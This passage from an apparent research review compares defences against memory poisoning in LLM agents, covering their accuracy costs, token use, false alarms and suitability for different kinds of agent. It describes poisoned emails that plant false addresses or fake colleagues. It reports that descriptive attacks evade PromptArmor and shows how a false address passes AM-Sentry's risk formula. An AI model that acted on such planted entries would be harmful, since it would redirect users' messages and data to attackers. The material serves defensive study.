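| Reranker | 2.2% of the memories it judged | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | Not given as one figure | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

The check at retrieval used the most tokens and withheld the most memories. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 of these decisions found that the memory's content justified only 2. Yet accuracy did not measurably fall, perhaps because other retrieved memories contained the same facts or because the withheld ones were irrelevant to the question.

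The reranker used more extra tokens than screening partly because the test included frequent questions, about one for every three conversation turns. Each reranked question used about six times as many extra tokens as each screened turn. An assistant that reads hundreds of emails for every question it answers would therefore use more tokens on screening new entries than on reranking.

The 4.7-point gain does not show that anomaly detection improves memory, because blocking one turn also changes which memories the system extracts from later turns. Bhowmik does not count the gain as a benefit. The 95% confidence intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so the evaluation could have missed a real loss of one or two points.

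The zeros for sanitisation and provenance checking are also specific to this test. Neither defence had anything to act on, probably because the conversations were ordinary chat with no outside documents. If an assistant stored facts from email and web pages, a provenance check would have much more to reject, including true information, as Karunanidhi found with strict trust ranking.

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study concluded instead that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik had accidentally run the reranker condition on a different language model from the baseline, which accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. Bhowmik also found that Mem0, the memory system in the test, writes the current date into its extraction prompt. Two memories built from the same conversation on different days matched on at most 47 of the 150 turns. A researcher who built the undefended and defended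 memories on different days could easily mistake that variation for harm caused by the defence.

### Security and usefulness in an office assistant

Torres and colleagues measured attack success and ordinary usefulness on the same agents. They gave agents with five different memory designs a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tried 16 attacks sent by email or calendar invitation. The agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on three larger models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

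Some attacks gave the agent a direct order. Others were descriptive, stating a false fact or making a polite request, for example by introducing an outsider as a new colleague who should receive copies of client proposals. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the direct orders but only 6% of the descriptive messages. The ExpeL agent was the least affected, acting on 28–63% of the descriptive attacks depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats memories as past examples rather than established facts.

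Their defence, AM-Sentry, combines a policy on what to save with a screen on what the agent retrieves. The saving policy has three levels of strictness. The loosest asks a language model whether an entry will be useful. The middle level has the model give scores from 0 to 1 and combines them with two formulas:

usefulness = 0.6 · utility + 0.4 · trust

risk = type · (1 − origin)

The agent saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

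These values help explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned entries on Gemini and 71% on GPT-5.4-mini in the tests. A false address in an untrusted email has a risk of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, so the agent saves it. But a new supplier's honest request to put an order number on every invoice is an instruction from an untrusted email, which has a risk of 0.8, so the agent rejects it.

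The strictest level uses a checklist of seven items, including whether the entry could redirect messages, and rejects the entry if it looks too dangerous. A second model then checks whether the first has been manipulated. This level admitted an average of 15% of poisoned entries on the three larger models, but 77% on Llama, which handled the checklist format poorly. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the behaviour of agents on the larger models, and 20% did so on Llama. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks succeeded on average across all four models.

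The measured loss of performance was small. Torres and colleagues scored each answer's similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1. For the memory design A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered this score by 0.01–0.04. The defences mostly left the agents' choice of tools unchanged. Llama's performance fell more because it blocked harmless entries indiscriminately, and ExpeL's performance also tended to fall as the policy became stricter.

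The strictest policy may disrupt ordinary work in a real office more than the tests suggest. A genuine change of address redirects messages just as a false one does, so the checklist could reject both. The tests covered information that had changed, but the published examples, a rescheduled demonstration and a new meeting room, do not redirect messages. The tests also covered one week of events, which leaves little time for a lost memory to matter. The attackers in the security tests did not know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

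Using a larger benchmark, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that many defences barely affect ordinary accuracy. They ran each of its 1,227 cases with and without a poisoned memory. The benchmark is called *MemPoison*, but it comes from a different team than the attack of that name.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 94.0% | 52.4% |
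| Consistency check before storage | 93.7% | 20.1% |
| LLM judge before storage | 93.8% | 17.8% |
| Several defences combined | 93.8% | 10.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% |
| Perplexity filter, adapted | 93.2% | 30.5% |

The standard perplexity filter reduced the agents' accuracy by a third and stopped hardly any attacks. Most of the loss came from answers that matched neither the correct response nor the attacker's, which suggests that the agents were missing information. Adapting the filter to the benchmark removed nearly all of this loss, so a defence's settings can matter more than its general type. But each case tests a particular piece of stored information, so the accuracy figures would not reflect the loss of other memories.

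### Delay, tokens and confirmations

Checks before storage can run in the background. Gowda found that screening with GPT-4o-mini added about 1.2 seconds per entry, whereas the MEMSAD embedding check took less than a millisecond. At that rate, GPT-4o-mini would take over three hours to screen 10,000 entries, but a user would rarely notice the delay if the agent screened new entries after each conversation. A check at retrieval makes the user wait for every answer, and it can use far more tokens than Bhowmik's reranker did. A-MemGuard, for example, roughly doubled the tokens used on health records.

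Confirmations take up the user's attention, and most of them are unnecessary because attacks are rare. In the example with 10,000 writes, only 8 of the 308 flagged entries are poisoned. If the writes were spread over a year, the user would be asked to confirm an entry almost every day, and about one in 38 of those requests would involve a real attack.

Monitors that watch an agent's actions also raise false alarms in ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message. Attacks that plant a false address often produce this pattern, but so does an ordinary request to email a colleague whose address is in memory. Across 13 models, the monitor's false positive rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. If 1% of sessions contained an attack,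 at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct.

Leong also tried checking the recipient, but this flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company. Requiring both warning signs still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the monitor as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

A narrower rule should interrupt people less often. Louck's defence, TMA-NM, prompts the user only about consequential actions that rely on outside information without enough trusted support.

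### What different agents could bear

No study has compared these costs across kinds of agent, so the following judgements are mostly reasoning from how people use each one.

A customer-service agent can probably lose memories without serious harm. The company's own database holds the orders and payments, and a customer whose earlier complaint is missing from the agent's notes can explain it again, though they may be annoyed. Long delays are harder to accept during a live chat, which favours screening after the chat ends. Asking the customer to confirm a change gives little protection if the customer is the attacker, so staff should decide whether to approve a large refund or a new payment address.

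A personal assistant often has the only record of what its user has said. Losing a minor preference is tolerable, especially if the assistant says it has no record of it and the user can repeat it. But strict ranking by trust would suit an assistant poorly if most of its useful information arrives by email. A few extra seconds of background screening and an increase in token use like the one Bhowmik measured seem easy to accept. The user could also confirm new payment details and backup locations, provided the assistant doesn't ask about everything else.

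For a clinical-record agent, a missing memory can be as dangerous as a false one. If a screen deletes a note about a drug allergy, the agent may answer as it would for a patient with no allergies. Some evidence suggests that existing checks are too imprecise for this setting. *MAFIA* (2026) tested A-MemGuard on an agent that uses the MIMIC-III hospital database and found that it flagged 41–48% of the harmless entries the agent retrieved. The memory also contained poisoned entries, which may have distorted the comparison between memories, so the rate could differ in ordinary use.

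At that rate, an agent that retrieved four harmless entries per question would raise nearly two false alarms each time, too many for a clinician to review. Delay and token use are probably the easiest drawbacks to accept, because a complete answer matters more than a few seconds in most routine work. The agent could use that time to check a doubtful entry against the original record, then show the entry with a warning if the doubt remains. Clinicians could confirm only rare changes with serious effects, such as linking one patient's number to another's.
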